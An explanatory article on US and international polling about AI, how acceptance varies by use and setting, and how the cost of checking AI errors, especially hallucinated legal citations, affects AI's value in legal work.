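# Public opinion on AI and why supporters and opponents talk past each other

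## What the polls ask and what people answer

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) includes whether people welcome the technology, which uses they would allow, and how fast they want it to develop. Pollsters now ask about it many times a year, and in the United States they find more negative views than positive ones. Supporters and opponents also argue with each other at work, at home and in politics, but they often have no specific disagreement because they are answering different questions.

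For example, a woman might tell a colleague that a chatbot summarized a pile of reports and saved her an afternoon, and he might answer that nobody can trust AI in court because it makes up cases. Both can be right, because they have different *settings* in mind. A setting is the use someone makes of AI together with the circumstances around it. She is thinking of a summary for her own reading, and he is thinking of a court filing. The *stakes*, meaning what a particular person stands to gain or lose from AI in a setting, also differ. She would have to reread some of the reports if the summary were bad, but a client could lose a case over an invented precedent.

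Her remark is a *capability claim*, a statement about what AI can or will be able to do, and how reliably. His is one too, though he probably also has in mind a *harm claim*, a statement about the damage AI does or will do, and to whom (clients lose cases they should have won). He could accept her point about the afternoon without changing his view, and she might well refuse to use a chatbot in her own lawsuit. So "supporter" and "opponent" are best kept for people who favour or oppose a stated use of AI, and one person can support one use and oppose another.

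### What a poll can measure

Pollsters measure at least three things that often get mixed together in headlines. Attitude is how someone feels about AI on the whole. Acceptance is whether they would agree to a stated use of it, and trust is whether they would rely on what it produces. The same people can be wary of AI overall and still accept particular uses. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, in which 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, yet the same respondents were generally open to AI in healthcare tasks if a human reviews the work. Some people also use AI without trusting it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on the field, includes a survey of 47 countries in which 58% of employees used AI at work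 at least semiregularly and 53% trusted it there. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it regularly and between 40% and 48% trusted it.

Who answers a poll matters as much as what the pollster asks. In a *probability sample*, the pollster draws respondents at random from the population. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, which anyone may join, and their results can be badly wrong. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed in an opt-in poll that the Holocaust is a myth, but 3% did when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

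Pollsters try to correct such samples by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily until the sample matches the population. CBS News (2026) ran a poll in May with the firm YouGov, which relies on an opt-in panel, and weighted it by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting corrects for those traits but not for whatever else makes a person sign up to answer surveys online. This is a concern with a subject like AI, where opinion may well be related to time spent online.

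### Pew's trend, and four other ways of asking

Pew has asked American adults nearly the same question six times since 2021. The question is how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel, and there are three possible answers: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) records one change of wording. The 2021 question was about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a short definition that mentioned recognising speech or pictures. The results below, in percent, come from that document and from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

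| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Concern about AI rose from 37% to 52% in Pew's surveys, while excitement fell from 18% to 9%. Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the months after ChatGPT's public debut. Since then the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small mean little when the latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew also changed the wording of its question, but that can't explain the jump, because the new wording was already in use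 in December 2022, when the answers were almost the same as a year before.

More than a third of respondents in this table chose the middle answer, which puts them in neither camp. Quinnipiac University's pollsters give people a starker choice, between AI doing more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and more good than harm. In March 2026, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. The negative share is close to the 52% in Pew's June result, but the positive share is far above Pew's 9%. One reading is that many of the people who gave Pew the middle answer lean positive when pushed. This is only a guess, because Pew asks about feelings and Quinnipiac about consequences, but it is a reason to be careful with any ratio of worried people to enthusiasts, which is almost six to one in Pew's figures and less than two to one in Quinnipiac's.

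Pollsters can also ask about hope and worry separately instead of putting them at opposite ends of one scale. Ipsos does this in the 30-country survey that Stanford HAI reproduces. In 2025, 59% of respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% agreed that these products make them nervous, so at least a tenth must have agreed with both.

Roser, who founded the research site Our World in Data, compared Pew's and Quinnipiac's results with three others in November 2026 to see which findings held despite such differences. He included only probability samples. Quinnipiac phoned 1,397 adults at randomly generated numbers. The other pollsters used panels they had recruited at random, mostly by post: Pew (3,488 adults), Gallup with Bentley University (3,270), Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* (2,545) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (1,320).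 In all five polls, negative views outnumbered positive ones. Gallup, which also offers a middle answer, found 9% positive, the same as Pew. Strong views were also more often negative: 17% told Ipsos that AI is an "extremely bad" thing for society, and 2% chose "extremely good".

Polls consistently find that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, at least when the questions are about AI in general. But the size of the gap is uncertain, and whether "most Americans" are negative depends on the answer options the pollster offers.

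### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI again in September 2026, after leaders of the companies building the most advanced models had called for a slowdown and President Trump had objected for fear of losing ground to China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes this dispute and reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

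The news probably doesn't explain this, because 63% had already told Pew in February, months before the leaders' calls, that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Only 19% called the pace about right, and 2% called it too slow. The "too fast" share is nearly the same in both polls, so it looks like the firmest opinion, and people without a settled view seem to choose one of the other answers when "not sure" isn't offered.

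Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found earlier that month that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

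Quinnipiac's most quoted number comes from the question "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", to which 38% answered very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in total. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That's a fair reading, but the belief may be weak. Because the question says "could potentially", a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly answer "somewhat concerned", and so can a person who puts it at one in three. The 38% who answered "very concerned" are probably the better measure of how many people feel strongly about the risk.

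Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose agents. The first worry requires only that AI be a useful tool for a criminal or an army, whereas the second requires that an agent be able to plan and act without anyone directing it. CBS found that most Americans worry about models acting on their own to harm people, so the 33% in Quinnipiac's forced choice doesn't mean that the rest dismiss the idea.

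### Who changed their minds

The national figure in Pew's series has stayed flat since 2023, but opinion within age groups has changed. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, a majority for the first time, and their excitement has fallen from 25% to 11% since 2021. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% to 47%. Young adults used to be the least worried group and are now about level with the rest. Gallup (2026) also found that young adults had become more negative, with the share of under-30s expressing no trust at all rising from 29% to 41% in a single year.

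Unfamiliarity doesn't explain negative views of AI. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), but in Pew's February survey 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned about AI, a reversal from earlier surveys. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, the figures were 49% and 56%. The overall share of concerned Americans barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so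 concern must have fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats.

The size of the new gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. It is seven points on Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or excited about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a 22-point gap in an AP-NORC poll, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a 24-point gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious". Part of the gap may come from worry about who is in charge of AI rather than about the technology itself. Between 2024 and 2026, a period that included a change of president, the share of Democrats without much confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from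 54% to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell.

### Using it and disliking it

In Pew's February survey, 49% of American adults said they use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and roughly a quarter said they use one every day. Pew changed the question slightly between the two surveys, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. In February, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, which 23% expected to be good and 31% expected to be bad.

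Regular use doesn't seem to make people much less worried about AI. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), half of all respondents were worried about AI, and so were 48% of daily users. The share who said they were angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

Many users still find chatbots useful. Thirty percent of adults told Pew Research Center that chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said they hurt it. Since half the sample doesn't use chatbots, about six in ten users report a benefit. Positive answers to this question outnumber negative ones six to one, contrary to the claim in Roser's title that Americans are more negative than positive however one asks. The woman with the saved afternoon is in these figures, and she may also, without inconsistency, be among the 40% who expect AI to be bad for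 society.

### Other countries

Two surveys, each covering 37 countries, came out within a week of each other in September 2026, and their headlines suggest opposite conclusions. In the newer one, Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries, and in 25 of them most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Pew's results, which Lippert (2026) presents in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, were much more negative. Concern outweighed excitement in most countries, according to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026) on the Russian news site АПН. It was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (52% each), while the exceptions included Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and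 Bangladesh. The surveys probably differ in large part because they asked different questions. Pew lets respondents say they are "equally concerned and excited", and in its 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center found that in many of them more people gave this answer than said they were mainly concerned. Pew counts people with mixed feelings on neither side, but they might still tell Gallup that their feelings are positive on balance. The pollsters agree on where worry is common. Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, and Diego-Rosell (2026) describes high levels of worry in the West in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*.

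### Concerned about what?

Pew's question tracks the public mood well over time, but it leaves open which AI people have in mind, and that has surely changed. In 2021 Pew gave speech and picture recognition as examples. A respondent in 2026 is more likely to think of a chatbot, or of the autonomous agents in the news that summer, so the figures, which rose from 37% to 52%, measure opinions about rather different things.

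"Daily life" doesn't name a use, either, and people judge uses very differently. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in April, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps, a balance of minus 50 points. The balance was minus 15 on the national economy and minus 4 on voters' own personal lives, where 30% said AI hurts and 26% said it helps, so the public's view of AI can look very different depending on which result is quoted.

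The word "concerned" also doesn't show what a respondent believes AI can do. Someone who opposes using chatbots in court may think they are too unreliable, while someone who fears for human survival expects AI to become extremely capable. Both would tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited.

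## How acceptance changes with the setting

Pew has also asked about particular uses of AI, and the answers range from broad support to strong opposition. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas. The table shows the percentages. Most of the remaining respondents were unsure, and the two lowest figures in the first column are sums of rounded shares.

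| Use | At least a small role | No role |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74 | 12 |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70 | 13 |
| Searching for fraud in claims for government benefits | 70 | 15 |
| Developing new medicines | 66 | 18 |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61 | 22 |
| Providing mental health support | 46 | 36 |
| Selecting people for a jury | 33 | 47 |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 27 | 60 |
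| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 19 | 66 |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 11 | 73 |

If 74% of Americans accept AI in weather forecasting and 73% reject it in religious advice, at least 47% must do both, so these answers can't come from two separate camps of supporters and opponents.

Some of these answers differ widely by education, while others differ little. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 85% want AI to have a role in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school diploma or less. But majorities at every level of education want no AI in matchmaking, so if a degree indicates greater knowledge of technology, that knowledge doesn't make people favour AI in every setting.

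Acceptance of AI can differ between uses even within a single sector. In Pew's healthcare survey of June 2026, Yam and colleagues found people most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding on insurance claims. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Forty-seven percent expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% expected it to improve. Someone who says she is for or against "AI in medicine" could have any of these uses or effects in mind.

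### Helping, replacing and watching

Pew asked about the ten uses in only one country. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. The researchers, from the University of Manchester, searched Google Scholar and Crossref for phrases such as "public attitudes" combined with "artificial intelligence", and found over 1,000 items. They scored each item by the words in its title and abstract, read the abstracts of the high scorers and removed irrelevant ones. That left about 150 studies, and they found the rest by following up references.

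The largest group, 99 studies, deals with AI in general. Security is the most common specific setting (29 studies), followed by healthcare (26), public administration (21) and education (17). Another 18 cover automated decisions, 16 generative AI, 10 self-driving vehicles and eight art and design, with some studies counted more than once. More than a quarter of the studies cover the United States, and all are in English.

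Across these settings, people tend to favour AI that helps a person judge and to resist AI that judges in the person's place. The usual terms are *augmentation*, when AI helps a person do a job, and *automation*, when AI does the job instead. In a 2020 German experiment that the review describes, people thought public authorities' decisions were less legitimate when AI was involved, but the drop was smaller if AI only supported an official. They consistently judged fully automatic decisions illegitimate.

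Biały and colleagues don't estimate the size of this preference because the studies asked such different questions. Instead, they describe patterns and illustrate them with single studies. There are exceptions. In a 2024 survey on autonomous weapons, where one might expect people to insist on a human, Japanese respondents showed no significant preference for remotely controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones.

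The review also describes resistance to AI surveillance, but its purpose seems to make a great difference. In one American study, almost 80% supported using licence plate readers to track a car that police suspected of involvement in a crime, while fewer than 30% supported using them to identify the owners of cars at voting locations. The device does much the same thing in both cases, but people's own stakes differ because many expect to vote and most don't expect to drive a car involved in a crime.

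### Making a picture and being shown one

People also use generative AI for things that hardly matter to anyone else. Someone who generates a picture of a dog for a birthday card can see at once whether it will do. If it looks wrong, she can ask for another, or she may send it anyway if the flaw is small. "Good enough" is a sensible standard because she knows what the picture is for and loses almost nothing if an attempt fails.

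Many people who make things with chatbots are pleased with the results but a little uneasy about them. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey in which chatbot users said the bots had inspired them to create something better than they would have made alone. But 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, and 39% felt at times that they were cheating.

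Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* covers how audiences expect to feel when they learn afterwards that AI was involved. Its questions start from something the respondent already likes ("Imagine you see a painting you really like"), so a lower opinion afterwards can't come from a visible flaw in the work. For a song, 38% said they would like it less and 58% said their view wouldn't change. The figures were 49% and 48% for a painting, and 56% and 36% for a news article they had felt informed by. The negative reaction was most common for a political candidate, whom 71% would like less on learning that AI had helped to write a speech.

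Of all age groups, young adults object most to AI in the arts. Among adults under 30, 66% would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. For the song, the figures were 53% and 26%. This may be part of young adults' wider pessimism about AI, which extends to its effect on their own lives, as McClain found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). Music and images may also matter more to how young people see themselves, but Pew's questions can't show whether they do.

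Surveys on music give similar results. In an Angus Reid Forum USA survey of 1,007 adults, 55% preferred artists not to use AI in their creative work, as did 71% of Generation Z, the youngest adults. About a quarter were fine with AI-enhanced music within limits. In a poll of 2,244 adults by Morning Consult and the University of Miami's music school, just over half were willing to listen to AI music, even from a favourite artist (Malay Mail, 2025), so some people who prefer human musicians would evidently still listen to it.

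Advertising shows a weaker form of the same split between sender and receiver. Biały and colleagues cite analyses of social media posts in which marketers were relatively positive about generative AI. On the receiving side, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people about an AI telemarketer in *Why (Not) Use AI?*. One called it immoral to have AI "try and sell you things", but 63 thought someone should develop such a system, though only 46 would use it. Outright hostility to AI in selling therefore looks like a minority view in this small group.

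Illustrators were among the more negative groups in the social media analyses, and they have a stake that neither the card's maker nor its recipient has. The birthday card probably takes no work from illustrators, because nobody would have hired one for it, but a publisher who generates a book cover may well be replacing a commission. Both are called "AI art", so a supporter thinking of the card and an opponent thinking of the cover can argue at length about different things. Pew's question about the painting doesn't settle their argument, because it covers only the viewer's reaction.

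### Subjective tasks, objective tasks and what they leave out

An influential explanation from Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) is that acceptance depends on how objective a task seems. In their experiments, people trusted algorithms less for subjective tasks, which seem to call for feeling or intuition, than for objective ones, which seem to rest on measurable facts. People also trusted an algorithm more when the researchers presented the task as more objective. A 2018 American experiment by Lee, summarised by Biały and colleagues, fits this explanation well. People judged human and algorithmic decisions about work schedules to be about equally fair, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating staff.

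Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general rule by combining the results of 163 earlier studies in a meta-analysis. They concluded that people prefer AI to a human when they think AI is more capable at the task and don't feel their case needs individual treatment. If either condition fails, people tend to prefer the human. Searching bank records for fraud meets both conditions. Mental health support probably fails the second for many people, even if the AI knows a lot about depression.

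Both ideas explain the top and bottom of Pew's list, but they explain reactions to AI-made work less well. A song and a campaign speech are both subjective, yet the share who would react badly is nearly twice as large for the speech. A loan decision seems to depend largely on figures, but 57% told Pew they would feel more negative about applying for a loan if they found out that AI would decide. Perhaps listeners expect a speech to show what the candidate thinks, so AI help looks like pretence, and perhaps loan applicants want a person to answer for a refusal. If so, honesty and accountability matter as well as the type of task.

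### Predicting acceptance from five qualities

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of explanation on 100 ways to use or treat AI, a fifth of which were about how people treat it. They began with twelve qualities and kept the five that predicted acceptance best in a pilot survey: whether the item is risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduces accountability. In the main survey, 589 Americans each considered 12 items, ticking the qualities that applied to each and then rating its acceptability from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The average ratings ran from 1.31 for letting AI decide about launching nuclear bombs to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

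The researchers then looked for weights that turn the five qualities into a rating. For the 40 personal uses, they got:

acceptability = 3.90 + 2.72 × benefit − 1.04 × risk − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

Each quality's value is the share of respondents who ticked it, from 0 to 1. The table shows these shares as percentages for four of the uses, along with the rating the equation gives and the rating people gave.

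| Use | Benefit | Risky | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability | Equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying automatically to invitations and messages | 56 | 21 | 29 | 24 | 31 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| Making an online dating profile more attractive | 48 | 19 | 84 | 35 | 35 | 3.44 | 3.23 |
| Relying on AI for spiritual guidance | 27 | 33 | 12 | 73 | 20 | 2.97 | 3.03 |
| Relying on AI for medical advice without a professional | 23 | 88 | 2 | 23 | 27 | 3.19 | 2.98 |

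The dating profile, the spiritual guidance and the medical advice all get a rating of about 3, but most people called the profile dishonest, the guidance unnatural and the medical advice risky. A more accurate AI might change some minds about the medical advice, but making the AI more persuasive would hardly make the dating profile more honest.

Eriksson and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one of the 100 uses at a time, fitting the weights to the other 99 and predicting the average rating of the one left out. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in average ratings between uses. Predictions based on risk and benefit alone, without the other three qualities, accounted for 69.6%.

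The 91.4% applies to averages and is a much weaker guide to any one person's view. Differences between uses made up only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings. The figure may also be partly circular, because someone who already dislikes a use may tick "risky" and "unnatural" for that reason. To check this, the researchers measured each quality separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, then averaged the two. The predictions then accounted for 46.6% of the variance. The qualities still predict a lot under this deliberately severe test, but the drop suggests that 91.4% overstates their predictive power.

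In the same check, people who accepted a use and people who rejected it largely agreed about which uses were riskier than others (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but they agreed much less about which were more beneficial (0.20). A supporter who tries to win over an opponent by playing down the risks may therefore be addressing the point where their views are closest, when the opponent mainly doubts the benefits.

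Benefit counted most for acceptance of personal uses of AI. For uses by organisations, benefit was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the other qualities, but reduced accountability was significant. People seem to consider what they would gain from AI when they imagine using it themselves, and who would be held responsible when an employer or a government uses it.

As with the licence plate readers, people's ratings of AI monitoring varied with its purpose. Monitoring employees' productivity scored 4.56 and monitoring public spaces for crime scored 4.35, both slightly on the acceptable side of the midpoint. Monitoring public spaces for breaches of social norms scored 3.42.

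### Health advice and replaced jobs

Mun and colleagues asked 197 people to judge AI systems and explain their judgements in their own words. About half judged five systems that would do a person's job, including the telemarketer. The other half judged five systems for personal health, such as one that gives nutrition tips. Participants said whether each system should be developed and whether they would use it. About 84% of answers favoured developing the health systems and 59% favoured developing the job systems, based on percentages converted from the researchers' average scores.

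Support varied greatly by job. Of the same 100 people, 83 wanted someone to develop an AI that does IT support, 52 wanted an AI lawyer and 38 an AI elementary school teacher. An AI that does IT support also replaces a person, so replacement alone doesn't determine whether people accept an AI. In the health group, 93% approved of the nutrition system and 67% approved of a system that gives medical advice, which belongs to a higher risk class under the European Union's AI Act.

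It is hard to tell from comparing the two groups whether people prefer AI in health or simply prefer help to replacement. The health systems mostly offer a person extra help, while each of the others takes over a named job. Including a health system that replaced nurses would have helped separate these explanations.

Mun and colleagues separated people's reasons into arguments about costs and benefits ("it saves time") and arguments from principle, such as that something is wrong in itself or that a person ought to do the job. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort the answers and compared its results with 100 answers that people had sorted. About nine in ten explanations for IT support and the nutrition system mentioned costs and benefits. People disagreed least about these two systems. Arguments from principle were most common for the schoolteacher, at 30%, and were associated with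 rejection.

What people said would change their minds also varied with the setting. For the health systems, they most often mentioned how well the system worked. For the jobs, they mentioned effects on society, such as unemployment, slightly more often than performance (45% against 43%). So two people can be equally open to persuasion but need quite different evidence.

### Imagined uses and real ones

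Nearly all of this research asks people to imagine a use of AI, and they may imagine it wrongly. Biały and colleagues describe a 2020 study of 264 visitors to an American state fair, in which 55% were uncomfortable with automated robotic surgery. But 88% believed, incorrectly, that surgical robots already operated on their own in ordinary practice. It's hard to know whether someone with that belief would refuse an operation in which a surgeon controls the robot.

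Disapproval doesn't always stop people from using AI, either. Of Mun and colleagues' 100 participants, 43 said they would use the AI schoolteacher, but only 38 thought anyone should develop it, so at least five would use it even though they didn't think anyone should develop it. In Elon University's survey, 65% of adults had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week, and 64% agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, so at least 29% were in both groups.

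People may not get the chance to act on their objections to AI-made work. In Pew's 2025 survey, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had made pictures, videos and text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. A listener who would like a song less if she knew AI had made it often won't find out, so play counts for AI music are poor evidence that people approve of it.

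Stated attitudes do seem to match behaviour in some settings. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of American adults were asking chatbots about the elections in October 2026, though about half of adults use chatbots for something. Pew also found some of the strongest resistance to AI in politics. The low figure could partly reflect a lack of interest in the elections, and asking a chatbot who is on the ballot is very different from letting it govern. Similarly, Eriksson and colleagues found that, of the 100 uses they studied, the ones people had most experience with also tended to be the most acceptable to them. People may avoid what they disapprove of, or they may come to approve of what they use, and a single survey can't separate the two.

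## Accuracy: what a mistake costs and who answers for it

An AI tool that makes a serious mistake one time in ten can be well worth using for a social media post and far too risky for a court filing. It depends on what a mistake costs and how hard mistakes are to find. The *checking cost* is the time and skill needed to find out whether an AI output is right, and a short formula combines it with the other quantities that matter:

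net value = B − C − p(1 − d)L

B is the value of the time saved, C the cost of checking, p the chance of a serious error, d the share of errors that checking catches, and L the loss if an error gets through. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Use | B | C | p | d | L | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual post | $20 | $0 | 10% | 0% | $5 | +$19.50 |
| Court filing, unchecked | $600 | $0 | 10% | 0% | $20,000 | −$1,400 |
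| Court filing, checked | $600 | $400 | 10% | 95% | $20,000 | +$100 |
| Court filing with a better AI, unchecked | $600 | $0 | 1% | 0% | $20,000 | +$400 |
| Court filing with a better AI, checked | $600 | $400 | 1% | 95% | $20,000 | +$190 |

The expected loss on the post is 50 cents, so even a perfect check would be worth only 50 cents. At the same error rate, the expected loss on the unchecked filing is $2,000, more than three times the $600 value of the time saved. Checking makes the filing worthwhile, but only $100 of the $600 is left after subtracting $400 for the check and an expected $100 loss from the errors it misses.

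With the better AI, the lawyer is $210 better off if she doesn't check. Checking saves her money only when pdL, the loss it prevents, is greater than C, its cost. With these figures, that means an error rate above about 2.1%. Below that, a lawyer who thinks only of money will stop reading the cases she cites, although she still has a duty to read them. One reason for the duty is that an error can also hurt her client, and L in the table covers only her own loss. If an error would cost her client another $40,000, the unchecked filing is worth nothing to the two of them together, while the checked one is worth $170.

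A supporter who says an AI is right 90% of the time and an opponent who says it is wrong 10% of the time agree about its accuracy, but they probably have different losses in mind.

### Yuvaraj's paradox

Some lawyers doubt that AI saves them anything once they count the checking. Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, makes a much-discussed version of this argument in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025). It starts from two flaws in generative AI. A model reproduces patterns from its training data without any built-in link to the truth, and users can't see how it arrived at an answer. Lawyers have strict duties of honesty and may not mislead a court. Since they can't judge an answer by its reasoning, they have to check it by hand, so the tool's net value is the efficiency it adds minus the effort of checking.

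Yuvaraj then argues that the benefits and drawbacks of using AI grow together. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, he explains that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes. He concludes that AI will often have negligible value for research, drafting and document review. According to Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he doesn't expect automatic checkers to solve the problem, because they may have the same two flaws.

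His equation has no term for errors that go undetected. In effect, he assumes that lawyers must check until d is close to 100%, however much work that takes. This fairly describes their duty in court, but it makes AI look worse in settings where people can reasonably accept a few mistakes.

The claim that the effort of checking rises in step with the savings is the weakest part of the argument, and Yuvaraj himself calls it a hypothesis. The effort depends on what the output contains, such as how many citations there are and how hard each one is to confirm. Above the Law gives the example of a research task that would take a lawyer ten hours. An AI returns an answer with 25 citations, and the lawyer must check that every case exists and supports the point, which could take eight hours, or about 19 minutes per citation. But a lawyer who did the research without AI would also have to read the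 cases, and the original ten hours presumably include that reading. If so, the AI still saves her the two hours she would have spent finding the cases, a modest gain.

### The practitioners' reply

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, also argues that AI doesn't create the duty to verify, since lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and even partners' drafts. It objects to judging AI by legal research alone, because firms use it for parts of many different files, and a lawyer who gets a usable first draft can edit it instead of starting from scratch. Verification is light for low-stakes tasks, as Law Journal Newsletters notes, and heavy for core legal work.

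A lawyer with more than three decades of practice disagreed in the comments. He said an invented case can take a long time to check because there is nothing to find, a problem lawyers don't have with textbooks and citation indexes. He also warned that an AI can leave out cases, so a lawyer who reads all 25 in its answer can still miss a 26th that goes against her client. Omissions lower d in the formula, and reading the output more carefully does little to raise it.

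Slaw's critique rightly faults Yuvaraj for having no studies that time lawyers at work, though its own example of a first draft of "60% quality" isn't a measurement either. Still, the practitioners are right that his conclusion doesn't extend to all legal work. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract she knows well, or for a politer version of an email, can see in a minute whether the result is good. Yuvaraj's case is much stronger for court filings, where every citation needs checking and a mistake can be very expensive.

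### How often legal tools are wrong

The critics also call it absurd to use a general chatbot for legal research and then blame AI for the result. But tools built for lawyers make mistakes too. A study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% even in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, said in its disciplinary order *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) that these were the most recent independent data it knew of.

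These rates can't go directly into the formula as p. Magesh and colleagues ran their queries in 2024, and the judges thought the tools might have improved since. The rates also count both invented cases and *inaccuracies*, where the case is real but the answer is wrong or the case doesn't support it. Some inaccuracies would do little damage in a filing, but the judges thought they might be more dangerous than invented cases in the long run, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them.

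Research on newer models is mixed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that hallucination rates for legal citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law and found that they did well on established contract principles and older case law, but their rate of confident errors reached 31.7% on recent changes to statutes. A lawyer who has long been happy with a tool on settled questions may therefore trust it too much on new ones.

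This makes p hard to know for any particular task. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer who must decide what to check without evidence of where her tool tends to fail. Her experience with the tool may mislead her because developers keep changing their models, sometimes without renaming them.

The value of d is uncertain too. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that a lawyer who checks only whether a case exists may miss other errors, although software that separates easy citations from difficult ones can shorten the review. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a quick check costs $100 and catches half the errors in the filing from the table. At an error rate of 10%, the net value is then −$500, which is better than with no check but worse than writing the brief without AI.

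### How much time they save

*Parthenon Law* (2026) compares the cost of an AI system for legal work with that of a human lawyer on 1,251 test matters. The system's computing cost averaged $0.81 per matter, against an estimated $4,399 for the lawyer. The researchers calculated the lawyer's figure from assumed working times, which average about twelve and a half hours per matter, and a rate of $349 an hour.

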